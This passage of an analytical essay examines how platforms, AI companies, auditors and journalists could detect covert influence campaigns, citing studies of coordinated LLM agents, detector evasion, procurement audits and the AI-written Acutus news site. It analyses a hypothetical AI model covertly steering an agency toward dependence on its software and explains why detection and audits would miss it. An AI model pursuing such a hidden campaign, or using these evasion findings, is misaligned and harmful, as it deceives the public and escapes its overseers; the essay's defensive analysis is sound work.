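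Outsiders could then check the institute's claims. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article, reported that one listed author had not known the site was using her name and another denied any association with it. At least two of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, which Brandt wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, reported that the site listed at least three of the council's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information from OpenAI.

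The institute rejected the accusations, arguing that other people's use of its name or publications does not prove cooperation, funding or a common purpose. That is true, and a lawful influence campaign could make the same argument. The copied articles and borrowed names made the institute's defense unconvincing. If it had paid willing scholars for original work, reporters would have had far less to check.

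### Tests against AI agents

AI agents may not need a leader, or even discussion, to act together. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network of 50 language-model agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. The simulation had three versions, each run three times for 50 rounds. In one, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met every five rounds to agree on a strategy.

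| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible ties within the campaign group | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Similarity of posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Overlap in what agents reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Agents that knew who their teammates were coordinated almost as closely as agents that planned together. Even the agents that knew only the goal wrote very similar posts, so most of the similarity must have come from their shared instructions. An investigator who hoped to intercept a plan might therefore find that the agents had never discussed one. The campaign agents did stand out clearly from the ordinary ones, which coordination detection depends on, but nobody had told them to hide.

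Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect malicious agents to hide. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents with lasting identities and memory that pursue shared goals with little human oversight and adapt as people respond. Coordination detection relies on accounts being so similar that chance is an unlikely explanation. If every agent has its own slang and posting rhythm, much of that similarity disappears. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that coordinated accounts already vary their timing and language.

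Schroeder and colleagues recommend continuous detection with public audits, but they accept that swarms could learn to imitate real grassroots movements. They aim to make campaigns more expensive, since they don't expect to prevent them all.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested the argument about varied content directly in *TeleTwin*. They took real messages from up to 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service, and added fictional campaigns of 5 to 20 channels written by a language model, so they knew which channels a detector should find. The percentages below give the chance that a detector rates a campaign channel as more suspicious than an ordinary one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

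| What the detector compares | Where it works | What weakens or defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts (100%) | Rewording each post (36% to 53%) |
| Shared links | Posts with a common link (100%) | Leaving out the link |
| Timing | Posts within five minutes (95% to 97%) | Spreading posts over six hours (42% to 54%) |
| Similar wording | Reworded posts with distinctive names (86% to 93%) | Vague claims without such names (74% to 80%) |
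| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day per channel (100%) | One vague campaign post a day (87% to 94%) |

Varied wording and timing thus defeated the older detectors, as Schroeder and colleagues had argued, but not the detector that compared meaning, even when half of a campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Campaigns evaded detection better by posting less often. Despite the figures of 87% to 94%, so many ordinary channels also scored highly that a list of the ten most suspicious contained, on average, at most one campaign channel.

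In the hardest case, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the campaign channels also flagged about 17% of ordinary ones. It wrongly flagged 30% of alternative geopolitics channels but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. Ten channels that each carry one campaign post a day still produce 70 a week. The invented campaign's authors would together produce about six texts a week, less than a tenth as many.

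Detection failed when Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated the test in a simulation where one language model wrote for both the campaign and about 100 ordinary channels. The simulated ordinary channels scored about 40 times higher for shared meaning than the real ones had, so the campaign no longer stood out. Some of the false alarms were ordinary channels that had repeated the campaign's story in their own words. Real AI users are surely more varied than the simulated channels, but the result suggests that detection will get harder as AI writes more of what people post.

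*Beyond Content* (2026) proposes relying more on how accounts behave over time, which may be a steadier signal than what they write. But accounts can learn to disguise their behavior too. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots, which developers had trained to change people's opinions while avoiding an automatic detector. The experimenters recruited 225 people, of whom 86 took an active part and reported accounts they suspected.

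Together, the participants' reports caught 51% of the bots with a precision of 67%. Participants missed 38 of the 80 bots entirely and did not improve over the five days. Most of the ready-made classifiers had lower precision than the participants, and one labeled every account a bot. La Gatta and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on accounts from the experiment and combined them with the human reports, which raised precision to 87% and recall to 68%, partly because people and classifiers tended to suspect different accounts.

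These figures are probably too favorable. The classifier that labeled every account a bot had a precision of 51%, which implies that about half the accounts in that comparison were bots. Bots would usually be much rarer on a real platform, which would make the base-rate problem far worse. Platforms would also have no labeled accounts from an undiscovered campaign. Even a perfect bot detector would not flag a human consultant who was unknowingly helping an AI.

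### What an AI company can see, and what it misses

A platform usually sees a post only once it is public, but an AI company may see the plan, the drafts and the instructions for disguising them while the operator is still preparing the campaign. The company can also examine all of an account's requests together, even if the results end up in different places. In a Kenyan case, Anthropic found a user who asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets that had to look like spontaneous public comment. The request made the tweets' purpose obvious, though each one might have seemed ordinary on X.

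This view could make the invented campaign much easier to detect. If a single account had produced all 400 acts, the AI company would already have the links that raise the signal from 0.12 standard deviations to 6. An operator could reduce this advantage by dividing the work among many accounts, as the operator in Bangladesh did.

The company would still need a reason to investigate. Anthropic defines influence operations by their intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence people, and a lawful campaign might show no sign of that intent. The Kenyan user ran the same process to advertise retail brands. A consultancy that writes bids and letters for many clients would also produce a lot of persuasive material for ordinary reasons.

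An AI company also cannot see the parts of a campaign that are done without its models. OpenAI's models did not produce the articles on the Burke Institute's website, and the Bangladeshi operator probably took the image descriptions to another company's model. Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing information, as when a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation.

This kind of record sharing isn't possible for open-weight models, because anyone can download one and run it privately. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasizes open-weight models that operators run themselves.

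The hardest case for an AI company would be its own model acting for itself, because there would be no customer with a suspicious plan and no account to close. If the model used ordinary customers' requests to nudge an agency toward one company's software, each account would contain only one or two of the campaign's acts.

To find the pattern, the company would have to pool its model's answers to thousands of unconnected customers and compare them with another model's answers to the same requests. If the company used the suspected model for this, it would be relying on that model to report its own campaign.

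## What auditors can see in contracts and payments

An AI company may see a bid while a customer is still drafting it, but the signed contract and the payment end up in the buyer's accounts. Auditors examine those accounts and can demand contracts, invoices and bank records that journalists and platforms have no right to see. These powers work best when a document is false or someone has ignored a rule.

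Suppose each of the invented campaign's 60 consultancy contracts is worth €40,000. The buyers are 30 public bodies that exchange data with the target agency, and each buys two contracts. As more of these bodies adopt the data formats the consultants recommend, the agency finds it harder to use any software but the AI's. The contracts cost €2.4 million in total, but each buyer spends only €80,000.

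### Why the 60 contracts would pass an audit

An organization's main yearly audit checks whether its accounts are right. Auditors seek evidence, for example, that a purchase took place, that the amount is correct and that the cost belongs to that year. For a consultancy contract, they might compare the invoice with the agreed price, look for the finished report and confirm that someone with authority approved the payment. In public bodies, they often check the procurement procedure too.

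All 60 contracts would pass these tests, because the procedure was proper, the price was normal and the consultants did the work. The accounts don't record why a consultant preferred one data format to another, so the auditor has no claim about it to test.

Auditors also ignore errors below a materiality level, the size at which an error could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. For a public body, this is often around 1% of annual spending. If each of the 30 buyers spends €200 million a year, each buyer's level is €2 million, or 25 times what it pays for its two campaign contracts. Auditors do add small errors together, and they treat some matters, such as fraud by a senior manager, as important at any size. Neither practice helps here, because the contracts contain no errors, even if an auditor examines all 60 together.

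Auditors test only a sample of payments, so most are never examined closely. One common method gives every euro the same chance of selection, which makes large payments more likely to be chosen. If an auditor makes 100 selections from €200 million of payments, a €40,000 contract has about a 2% chance of being in the sample. Across all 30 buyers, the chance that some auditor examines at least one campaign contract is about 70%, but the chance that any auditor examines both of a buyer's campaign contracts is only about 1%. Even then, the combined signal from those two contracts would be 0.42 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for all 60.

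Auditors look harder at deals with related parties, meaning people and companies that control the organization or can strongly influence it, such as directors, their close relatives and the firms they own. The auditor gets a list of these parties from the managers, compares it with the list of suppliers and looks for odd terms. This check looks for links between a supplier and the buyer. The campaign's suppliers are instead linked to each other by an AI that helped them win work, and that, like using the same bank, does not make them related in accounting terms.

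The last obstacle is that an audit covers only one organization or one group under common control. An auditor can see what a buyer paid a consultancy, but normally not what the other 29 buyers paid for similar advice. A national audit office may have access to all 30 sets of accounts, which puts it in a much better position. But its staff must still give a separate opinion on each set, and a clean opinion would be correct for all 30.

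### Contracts split to stay under a limit

Auditors can find patterns in small acts when a law specifies which acts to add together. Most governments require open competition for contracts above a certain value. An official who wants to favor one supplier can avoid this requirement by splitting a large purchase into several small ones that each look ordinary.

Open Contracting Partnership's *Divide and conquer* (2020) describes a typical case from Spain, where goods contracts above €15,000 needed an open tender. The Zaragoza Air Base had €49,000 for supplies to renovate a kitchen. In less than two months it signed six contracts with the same company, each for less than €15,000. One was for two ovens, one was for a fridge, and the other four were for items such as cupboards and a dishwasher.

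Civio's *Thousands of public contracts fail to comply with the law* (2020) explains that Spanish law at the time forbade awarding a company another small contract once the total value of its small contracts reached a limit. To find violations, Civio, a nonprofit organization, downloaded more than 346,700 low-value contracts and grouped them by buyer, supplier and year. In the first seven months of 2019, more than 6,500 contracts worth over €53 million appeared to break the rule. These made up over 5% of the low-value contracts published in that period. Civio cautioned that some of the contracts its database flagged might have an innocent explanation.

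Civio sent its findings to about 20 oversight bodies. In early February 2020, the government changed the law by decree, so that giving one company several small contracts in the same year was no longer illegal. It said the old wording was ambiguous and caused problems for small towns. Anyone can still group the contracts as Civio did, but the total no longer breaks that rule. A single clause can therefore determine whether a pattern of small acts counts as a violation.

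### The bunching test

Researchers can also look for manipulation without linking any contracts, by counting how many fall just below a limit. *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (Palguta and Pertold, 2015) applied this "bunching" test to more than 45,000 Czech procurements from 2005 to 2010. After a reform in July 2006, officials could choose which companies to invite, as long as they invited at least five and their own estimate of the contract's value was below a set amount.

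The test begins by sorting contracts into narrow intervals of estimated value, in this case 250,000 Czech crowns (about $12,500) wide. The researchers then fit a smooth curve to the number of contracts in each interval, leaving out the three intervals just below the limit. The curve predicts how many contracts those three would hold if the limit made no difference. Two figures summarize the result:

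Excess = actual contracts just below the limit − predicted contracts

Relative excess = excess / average predicted contracts per interval

For construction, the excess was 581 contracts, or 9.35 times what the curve predicted for an average interval. The curve therefore predicted an average of about 62 contracts per interval. The relative excess was about five times its standard error, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

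| Type of contract | Excess contracts | Relative excess | Rise in share won by firms with hidden owners | Extra price paid to such firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 581 | 9.4 | 2.9 percentage points | 8.9 percentage points |
| Services | 501 | 3.0 | 1.3 percentage points | 6.3 percentage points |
| Goods | 282 | 2.0 | No clear change | No clear difference |

The 1,364 excess contracts were about 11% of all those awarded under the new procedure. To test whether the spike had an innocent cause, such as a preference for round numbers, Palguta and Pertold also compared the years before and after the reform. The number of contracts in the last interval below the limit rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. The spike for construction also stayed at the legal limit when building prices changed. If it had reflected real demand for projects of a certain size,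 it would have moved with inflation.

The two columns on hidden owners are the best evidence that some officials had bad motives. At the time, Czech companies could issue shares that belonged to whoever held them, with no record of the holder's name. In construction, firms with such shares became about three times as likely to win contracts just below the limit. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017), the published version of the study, also reports a threefold rise. But the test, like higher criticism, can't identify which contracts officials manipulated.

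A spike in contracts just below a limit need not involve anything illegal or harmful. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) studied about 120,000 contracts in Colombia, where buyers with larger budgets face higher limits. It compared buyers just under a budget cutoff with similar buyers just over it, and found about 60% more contracts than expected below the lower of two limits. Most of the excess seemed to come from officials lowering a purchase's estimated value, which is legal in Colombia, unlike splitting a purchase. The manipulation had almost no bad effect on results such as the number of bidders. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) found a similar spike in US federal contracts, and the contracts that received more scrutiny turned out worse.

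The Colombian result is partly encouraging for watchdogs because it shows that statistics can reveal a pattern of lawful acts. But the pattern was visible because thousands of officials responded to the same limit. An AI with no need to avoid open tenders would have no reason to price its contracts just below such a limit. In the Czech data, the curve for services predicts about 166 contracts per interval, and the actual count would typically differ from that by about 13 through chance alone. If the campaign's 60 contracts were spread evenly over 20 such intervals, they would add three to each.

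Ivars and Olave Cruz also tried to find split contracts directly. They linked contracts of the same type from the same buyer if their dates and durations differed by no more than seven days and their values by no more than 30%. They call this method naive because an official could defeat it by varying the amounts or waiting a few months. It would find none of the campaign's contracts unless a buyer signed both of its campaign contracts in the same week.

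### Red flags and company owners

Many oversight bodies now use software to search procurement data for red flags, which are features that often accompany corruption. Examples include a tender with a single bidder, a very short deadline and a supplier founded just before it won. Open Contracting Partnership's *Red Flags in Public Procurement* (2024) lists 73 such indicators. The Open Data Charter describes systems that alert investigators when an indicator passes a set level, and stresses that an alert points to a risk of corruption but does not prove it.

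Investigators can pool red flags to some extent by counting how many a supplier collects over several years, but the campaign's suppliers would collect very few. They are qualified firms that win ordinary shares of the market in properly run competitions. Only the advice they give is unusual, and procurement databases rarely include consultants' reports. Someone would have to gather the reports from all 30 buyers and notice that they favor the same formats. AI can now read thousands of documents, which makes that search technically easy, but no red flag would prompt anyone to start it.

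Auditing for broken rules can push public bodies toward purchasing procedures with fewer rules. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that Chilean auditors made more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct contracts, and detected twice as many infractions. After an audit, public bodies held fewer auctions, and small, local and existing suppliers became more likely to win. An AI whose clients already supplied those bodies would benefit from this shift without taking any action.

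Ownership registers can reveal links between firms that contracts don't show. If five apparently independent bidders share an owner, an investigator can treat their bids as a group. This isn't possible where the law lets owners stay anonymous. The Czech researchers matched each winning firm to the official company register and could see which firms had untraceable owners, but not who the owners were.

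The United States has recently given up much of its information about company owners. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most companies to report their real owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted US companies and US citizens and residents. U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced on August 11 that the exemption was permanent and FinCEN would delete the information US persons had already filed. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), the rule took effect on August 14. Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they need not name owners who are US persons.

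How much this matters depends on whether a campaign creates its suppliers or hires existing ones. An AI that worked through newly created companies would leave a trail of owners, though that trail is now harder to follow in the United States. The invented campaign uses existing consultancies with real, unrelated owners, so even a complete and accurate register would show no connection between them.

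### How much fraud goes undetected

Auditors miss a great deal even when a violation exists. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how much by studying the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large American public companies. In late 2001 a huge accounting scandal broke at one of its clients, the energy company Enron. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, while journalists and investors searched their accounts for similar fraud.

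The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the companies could not have known that the extra scrutiny was coming. The calculation rests on two assumptions, that fraud had been equally common in both groups, and that the scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients. The share of fraud that normally comes to light is then a simple ratio:

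Share detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate at former Andersen clients

For example, if 1% of the other companies and 3% of the former Andersen clients were caught, the share detected would be one-third. The researchers' best estimate is also one-third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. From this and the number of known cases, they estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

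The first assumption is fairly well supported. Before the scandal, Andersen's clients looked no more prone to fraud than others on eight measures, and the difference between the groups largely disappeared in 2004–2006. The second is probably false, since some fraud must have gone undetected despite the scrutiny, which would put the true share detected below one-third. The true share could also be higher, because nervous new auditors may have corrected borderline figures that nobody would normally call wrong. The cases are few, including only 21 frauds that auditors detected, and all are more than 20 years old. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because the companies settled out of court and nobody proved intent.

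The estimate can't be applied directly to lawful acts, because it counts misstated accounts, lawsuits and enforcement actions, which a lawful influence campaign wouldn't produce. But it makes a low detection rate for such campaigns more plausible. Securities fraud involves a false or missing statement, harms investors who can sue, and attracts regulators whose job is to find it. If two-thirds of it still goes unnoticed, a campaign with none of these features should be harder to find. Auditors also don't catch most of the fraud that does come to light. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), by the same researchers, found that detection relied more on employees, the media and industry regulators.

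The Andersen case also shows how useful a link can be. Sharing an auditor was enough to put 353 companies under suspicion, and the extra scrutiny roughly tripled the misconduct that came to light. Similar suspicion about the 60 consultancy contracts would achieve much less. The contracts are lawful, so a second look would turn up the same valid invoices and finished reports, not the false figures it can find at a fraudulent company.

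### Audits of value for money and dependence

Public audit bodies often look for more than errors and broken rules. The UK's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office, among others, also judge whether public money is well spent. They can criticize an agency for depending too heavily on one supplier even if every contract was lawful. This is probably the best reply to the claim that auditors would find nothing.

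Such an audit could also avoid the linking problem. Its staff could work out how many of the target agency's systems depend on one company's software, what it would cost to switch and whether any competitor could still bid. They could do this without knowing about the 60 contracts, the 40 hires or the 300 texts. All 400 acts were meant to produce this dependence, so it should be much easier to see than any single act.

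Audit bodies have looked at lawful dependence before. In November 2013, the National Audit Office published a study of the role of four large contractors, Atos, Capita, G4S and Serco, in British public services. But these were some of the government's best-known suppliers, and a few months earlier ministers had accused two of them of overcharging for the electronic tagging of offenders. Audits that pieced together a dependence built from many small contracts with unconnected firms are much harder to find.

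An audit office can study only a few dozen subjects in depth each year, and it tends to choose those with large budgets or known problems, so it is likely to overlook software that is cheap and works well. By the time replacing that software would cost enough to attract attention, the influence campaign may have achieved its aim.

Auditors who found that an agency depended on one supplier would also have trouble explaining why. Public bodies often become tied to a supplier because its product is good or because changing systems is a nuisance. The agency's accounts would look much the same if an AI influence campaign had caused the dependence. Auditors could still recommend open data formats or a second supplier without knowing the cause, and those changes would weaken any campaign behind it.

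## How journalists and researchers get from one odd event to a pattern

Journalists can't demand records as auditors can, but they aren't limited to one organization's accounts. A reporter can follow a lead from a contract to a letter in a newspaper to the person who got a job, so journalists could in principle connect all three parts of the invented campaign. But they need somewhere to start, usually a tip or an event that looks odd.

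Academic researchers have found lawful influence without a tip by searching years of public records. Their studies are the best evidence that a pattern of lawful acts can be found, but the findings came 15 to 20 years after the earliest acts.

### From a tip to a name

In most investigations of this kind, a reporter checks that the odd event is real, looks for others like it, and then looks for whatever connects them, such as money, an owner or an address. Finally, the reporter names someone responsible and asks them for a reply.

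The Los Angeles Times' *Mystery Ohio news site boosting Ramaswamy's Amy Acton ad* (2026) examines a Facebook ad that promoted a Republican candidate's campaign video. The Buckeye Bulletin, which ran the ad, called itself an Ohio news platform but named no authors, staff or funders. Meta's advertising data showed that a California nonprofit, the Lincoln Media Foundation, managed the site's accounts. Tax documents showed that the foundation shared at least two executives with the Lincoln Club, a conservative donor group. A researcher who had identified seven similar sites in 2024 recognized the tactic. Neither the site nor the two organizations responded to the newspaper. Because the links were in routine records, the reporters could find them without relying on anyone's mistake.

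Reporters sometimes publish a story without being able to name who is responsible. NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026) began with answers from ChatGPT that cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 of the Beacon's stories were about one Democratic candidate for Congress. The security firm VisionHeight had identified a group of 37 such sites, but NPR could not find or reach their operators. One of the candidates and the Democrats' House campaign committee denied involvement. The story was still worth publishing because political ads posing as local news are deceptive whoever pays for them. An editor would have much less reason to run a story about a group of honest articles published under real names.

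Funding can connect acts that look unrelated or even opposed. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns for the US midterm elections. (Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates.) One ad said voters could trust a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Software that grouped ads by message would put these two in opposing groups.

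The money can be hard to trace, however. A complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) accused two super PACs backed by AI investors of hiding whom they paid by sending over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence (Birnbaum, 2026).

In another case, an address gave reporters a better link. Popular Information's *The money behind a network of sham "progressive" super PACs* concerns committees that spent millions in Democratic primaries. One of them, Lead Left PAC, listed a mailbox in a Staples store in Tallahassee as its address. Of roughly 48,500 committees that had filed with the FEC since 2016, only two others used that address. The match would have proved almost nothing if thousands of committees had shared it. The two other committees both had ties to a firm whose founder was also treasurer of a leading Republican super PAC.

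Official filings later confirmed the connection. Lead Left and two similar committees had received all their money from another super PAC, which a Republican nonprofit had funded. A fourth committee did not yet have to name its donors, but all four filed their reports within 32 seconds of one another, using the same Republican software. IBTimes UK's *A McCarthy-Linked Nonprofit Quietly Bankrolled 'Liberal' Pop-Up PACs* (2026) explains that new committees can spend heavily before a vote and report their donors only afterwards. The filings also did not show who funded the nonprofit, because it does not have to disclose its donors.

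### The Acutus case

The Wire by Acutus, a news site with no named editors or reporters, launched on December 29, 2025. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) exposed it on April 24, 2026, after 116 days and 94 articles. The investigation took about a week, so for nearly all of that time nobody had noticed anything odd.

A reporter called "Michael Chen" emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, asking for comments on an AI bill in Tennessee. The email came from a generic address, already included the article's full title, framed the subject in a loaded way and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded it to Johnston at the Midas Project, a group that investigates AI companies.

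Johnston could not find a reporter by that name at Acutus, and then ran all 94 articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 69% of them as fully AI-written and 28% as partly AI-written, and classified the other three articles as human-written.

The site's own code was stronger evidence, because it did not depend on a detector's accuracy. Anyone with a browser could see parts of the editing system, including a button labeled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for questions an "AI interviewer" should ask. The site also exposed its internal record of each article. An automated reviewer listed problems, and someone typically dealt with all of them in 44 seconds and published the article 10 seconds later. The reviewer's overall verdict on 42 articles was still "needs_revision". Michael Chen was almost certainly a program, and at least one Harvard professor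 seems to have given it an interview believing that Acutus was the work of independent journalists.

To find out who ran Acutus, Johnston looked for people who had promoted it. Only four posts on X linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, the president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Acutus had quoted Hynes in an article without mentioning any connection. The site's subjects also matched the firm's client list. One article attacked pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run prescription drug plans, ten days before President Trump signed a law to reform them. A drug makers' association that had lobbied for the law was a Novus client, and the article's internal source log listed the association's statements.

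### Who paid for Acutus

Johnston's evidence about how the site worked is much better than the evidence about who paid for it. The suggested funding route runs from Leading the Future, a $125 million super PAC, through the consulting firm Targeted Victory to Novus and then Acutus. Parts of it are documented. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, which Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded, and Novus lists Targeted Victory as a client.

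None of those facts shows that money for Acutus took that route. A client list does not show what the client bought. For the money to have taken that route, Novus must have run the site, Targeted Victory must have hired it to do so, and the super PAC's money must have paid for the work. If each of these claims were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all three being true would be only about 51%. Johnston used words such as "appears" and "if I'm right", and Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, called the links to OpenAI circumstantial.

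Leading the Future's reply made part of the inference more likely. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, the super PAC said it had not known about Acutus and did not use it, but that an outside vendor seemed to have used it without the super PAC's knowledge. It said it had ended the vendor's contract. So someone the super PAC was paying probably did use Acutus, but the super PAC did not name the vendor or acknowledge that anyone had ordered the work.

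OpenAI denied any corporate affiliation with the super PAC or its sister nonprofit, Build American AI, said it had given them no funding or other support, and described Brockman's donations as personal. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes a super PAC spokesperson as also saying that OpenAI had never funded the group. But the director of Build American AI told Transformer that "the corporate funders all have a say", and Obsolete reports that the director had named OpenAI as a funder in a text message. Johnston's article includes no reply from Hynes or Novus.

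Johnston was not a neutral observer and had accused the same political network of using an anonymous Twitter account to target Johnston personally. This matters more for the conclusions about motive than for the code, which anyone could inspect. The exposure seemed to stop the site. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) found in August that the site had published nothing since, though it had attracted almost no readers anyway.

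### Which clues would remain without careless humans

Nearly everything that gave Acutus away was avoidable.

| Clue | Would a careful operator leave it? |
|---|---|
| A strange interview request | No, a real freelancer could ask the questions |
| Mostly AI-written articles | Perhaps, but honest writers use AI too |
| Editing tools in public code | No |
| Posts by a public relations executive | No |
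| Subjects that match a client list | Yes, if the list is public |
| Articles timed to suit a pending law | Yes, because timing makes them more useful |

The last two clues are harder to remove because they come from the campaign's purpose. An operator trying to influence a decision has to address it before it is made. In the invented campaign, all 300 texts would favor one agency's use of one product, and many would appear before a relevant decision.

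A reporter could begin with whoever benefits and work backward. But praise for the software company and the timing of the comments only show that someone has an interest, because satisfied customers would also praise the company and write when the agency asked for comments. An AI acting for itself would not have a client list. If it wanted the agency to depend on the software for some later purpose, the obvious beneficiary would be the company that sells it, which might know nothing about the campaign.

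### Lawful influence in public records

Researchers can sometimes test such an interest statistically. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues asked whether large American companies use charity to win favor with members of Congress. In 2010, for example, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity named after Joe Baca, a congressman on a committee that dealt with financial matters, while Walmart was fighting over credit card fees. The gift was legal and proves nothing by itself.

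The researchers collected tax records from 324 corporate foundations for 1998–2014. They also used lobbying reports, which list the issues each company cares about, and committee assignments, which show the issues each member of Congress handles. For each pairing of a company and a legislator, they counted the issues the two had in common. They then tested whether the company's foundation gave more to charities in the legislator's district when that number rose.

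This design deals with several innocent explanations. A company may give generously to a district because it has a factory there, but that reason doesn't change when the local representative joins a new committee. The researchers compared each foundation's giving to the same district over time, and allowed for changes that affected all foundations' giving to that district. Donations rose with the number of shared issues. They also fell when a legislator left Congress, and then recovered. In a separate comparison, charities with a politician on the board were more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as similar charities without one.

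To estimate how much giving was political, Bertrand and colleagues used companies' political action committees (PACs), which donate directly to candidates, as a yardstick. They assumed that all PAC donations are political. If all charity were political too, it should respond just as strongly to a legislator's committee seat. It responded far less:

Political share of charity = response of charity / response of PAC donations = 0.040 / 0.637 ≈ 6.3%

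A 10% rise in shared issues went with roughly 6% more in PAC donations but only about 0.4% more in charitable giving. Applying the estimate to the $18 billion that American companies gave to charity in 2014 implies about $1.13 billion of political giving, or 2.5 times what PACs gave candidates in a year.

The percentage depends on the model. Other versions put it as high as 15.9%, and it doubles to 12.6% if a committee seat raises the value of a PAC donation twice as much as it raises the value of a charitable one. The dollar figure is less certain. Foundations made only about $5.5 billion of the donations in 2014, and companies don't have to disclose who receives the gifts they make directly. Bertrand and colleagues suspect that these direct gifts include the ones companies most want to hide.

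Their second study, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), is even closer to the invented campaign because it concerns letters to regulators. US agencies must publish proposed rules and consider public comments. The researchers identified 981,232 comments from organizations between 2003 and 2016 and matched them with grants from corporate foundations. The resulting sample had 892 companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had received grants.

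They found three patterns:

- A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money in the preceding year.
- The two comments were also more alike than other pairs on the same rule, and most alike in the year after a donation.
- When a recent grantee had commented too, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to the company's comment.

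Nonprofits may be selling their support, or companies may be funding groups that already agree with them so that those groups can afford to speak. Bertrand and colleagues cannot rule out the second explanation, but they note that the same company and nonprofit resembled each other more after a donation than at other times, so a company would have to time its gifts to moments of unusual agreement for that explanation to hold. Even if it does, a regulator who doesn't know about the money may mistake a subsidized opinion for an independent one.

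These patterns took much longer to come to light than the journalists' cases.

| Case | Time from earliest act to finding | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Lead Left PAC | Under 2 months | Who funded the nonprofit behind it |
| Acutus | 116 days | Who ordered and paid for it |
| Buckeye Bulletin | About 7 months | Who funded it |
| Grantees' comments | About 15 years | Which comments the money affected |
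| Corporate charity | About 20 years | Which gifts were political |

Bertrand and colleagues released the first version of their charity study in March 2018, when the oldest donations in it were 20 years old. The delay depended partly on when somebody thought to look, and repeating the study with newer records should be faster. But some delay is unavoidable, because the method needs years of repeated dealings between the same organizations.

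Both studies also pooled hundreds of companies, which let them show that corporate giving as a whole is partly political even if no single company's pattern stood out from chance. A watchdog looking for one AI's campaign would have no comparable group to pool. It would also lack the equivalent of lobbying reports, which the researchers used to learn what each company wanted, and of grants, which they used to decide whom to compare. If each of the 300 texts came from a different writer who received no money, the researchers' method would have almost no data to work with.

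### What local newspapers prevent

Journalists may also discourage misconduct that they never report, because people expect them to notice it. In a 2022 study, Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter found that after a local newspaper closed, violations at nearby facilities of listed companies rose by 1.1% and the penalties for them rose by 15%.

Public borrowing costs are a more useful measure for lawful acts, because they can rise without anyone breaking a rule. Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found in 2020 that newspaper closures raised local governments' borrowing costs by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points, or about $650,000 for a typical bond issue. Government wages and deficits also rose. This suggests that local reporters restrain wasteful decisions as well as illegal ones. However, waste is much easier for a reporter to recognize than a sensible contract that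 also suits an AI.

There are far fewer such reporters than there used to be. A 2025 index by the media database company Muck Rack and the campaign group Rebuild Local News estimated that the United States had the equivalent of 8.2 local journalists per 100,000 people, down from about 40 in 2002. Northwestern University's 2025 survey of local news counted 213 counties with no local news source. A small public body targeted by an influence campaign might therefore have no reporter who covers it regularly.

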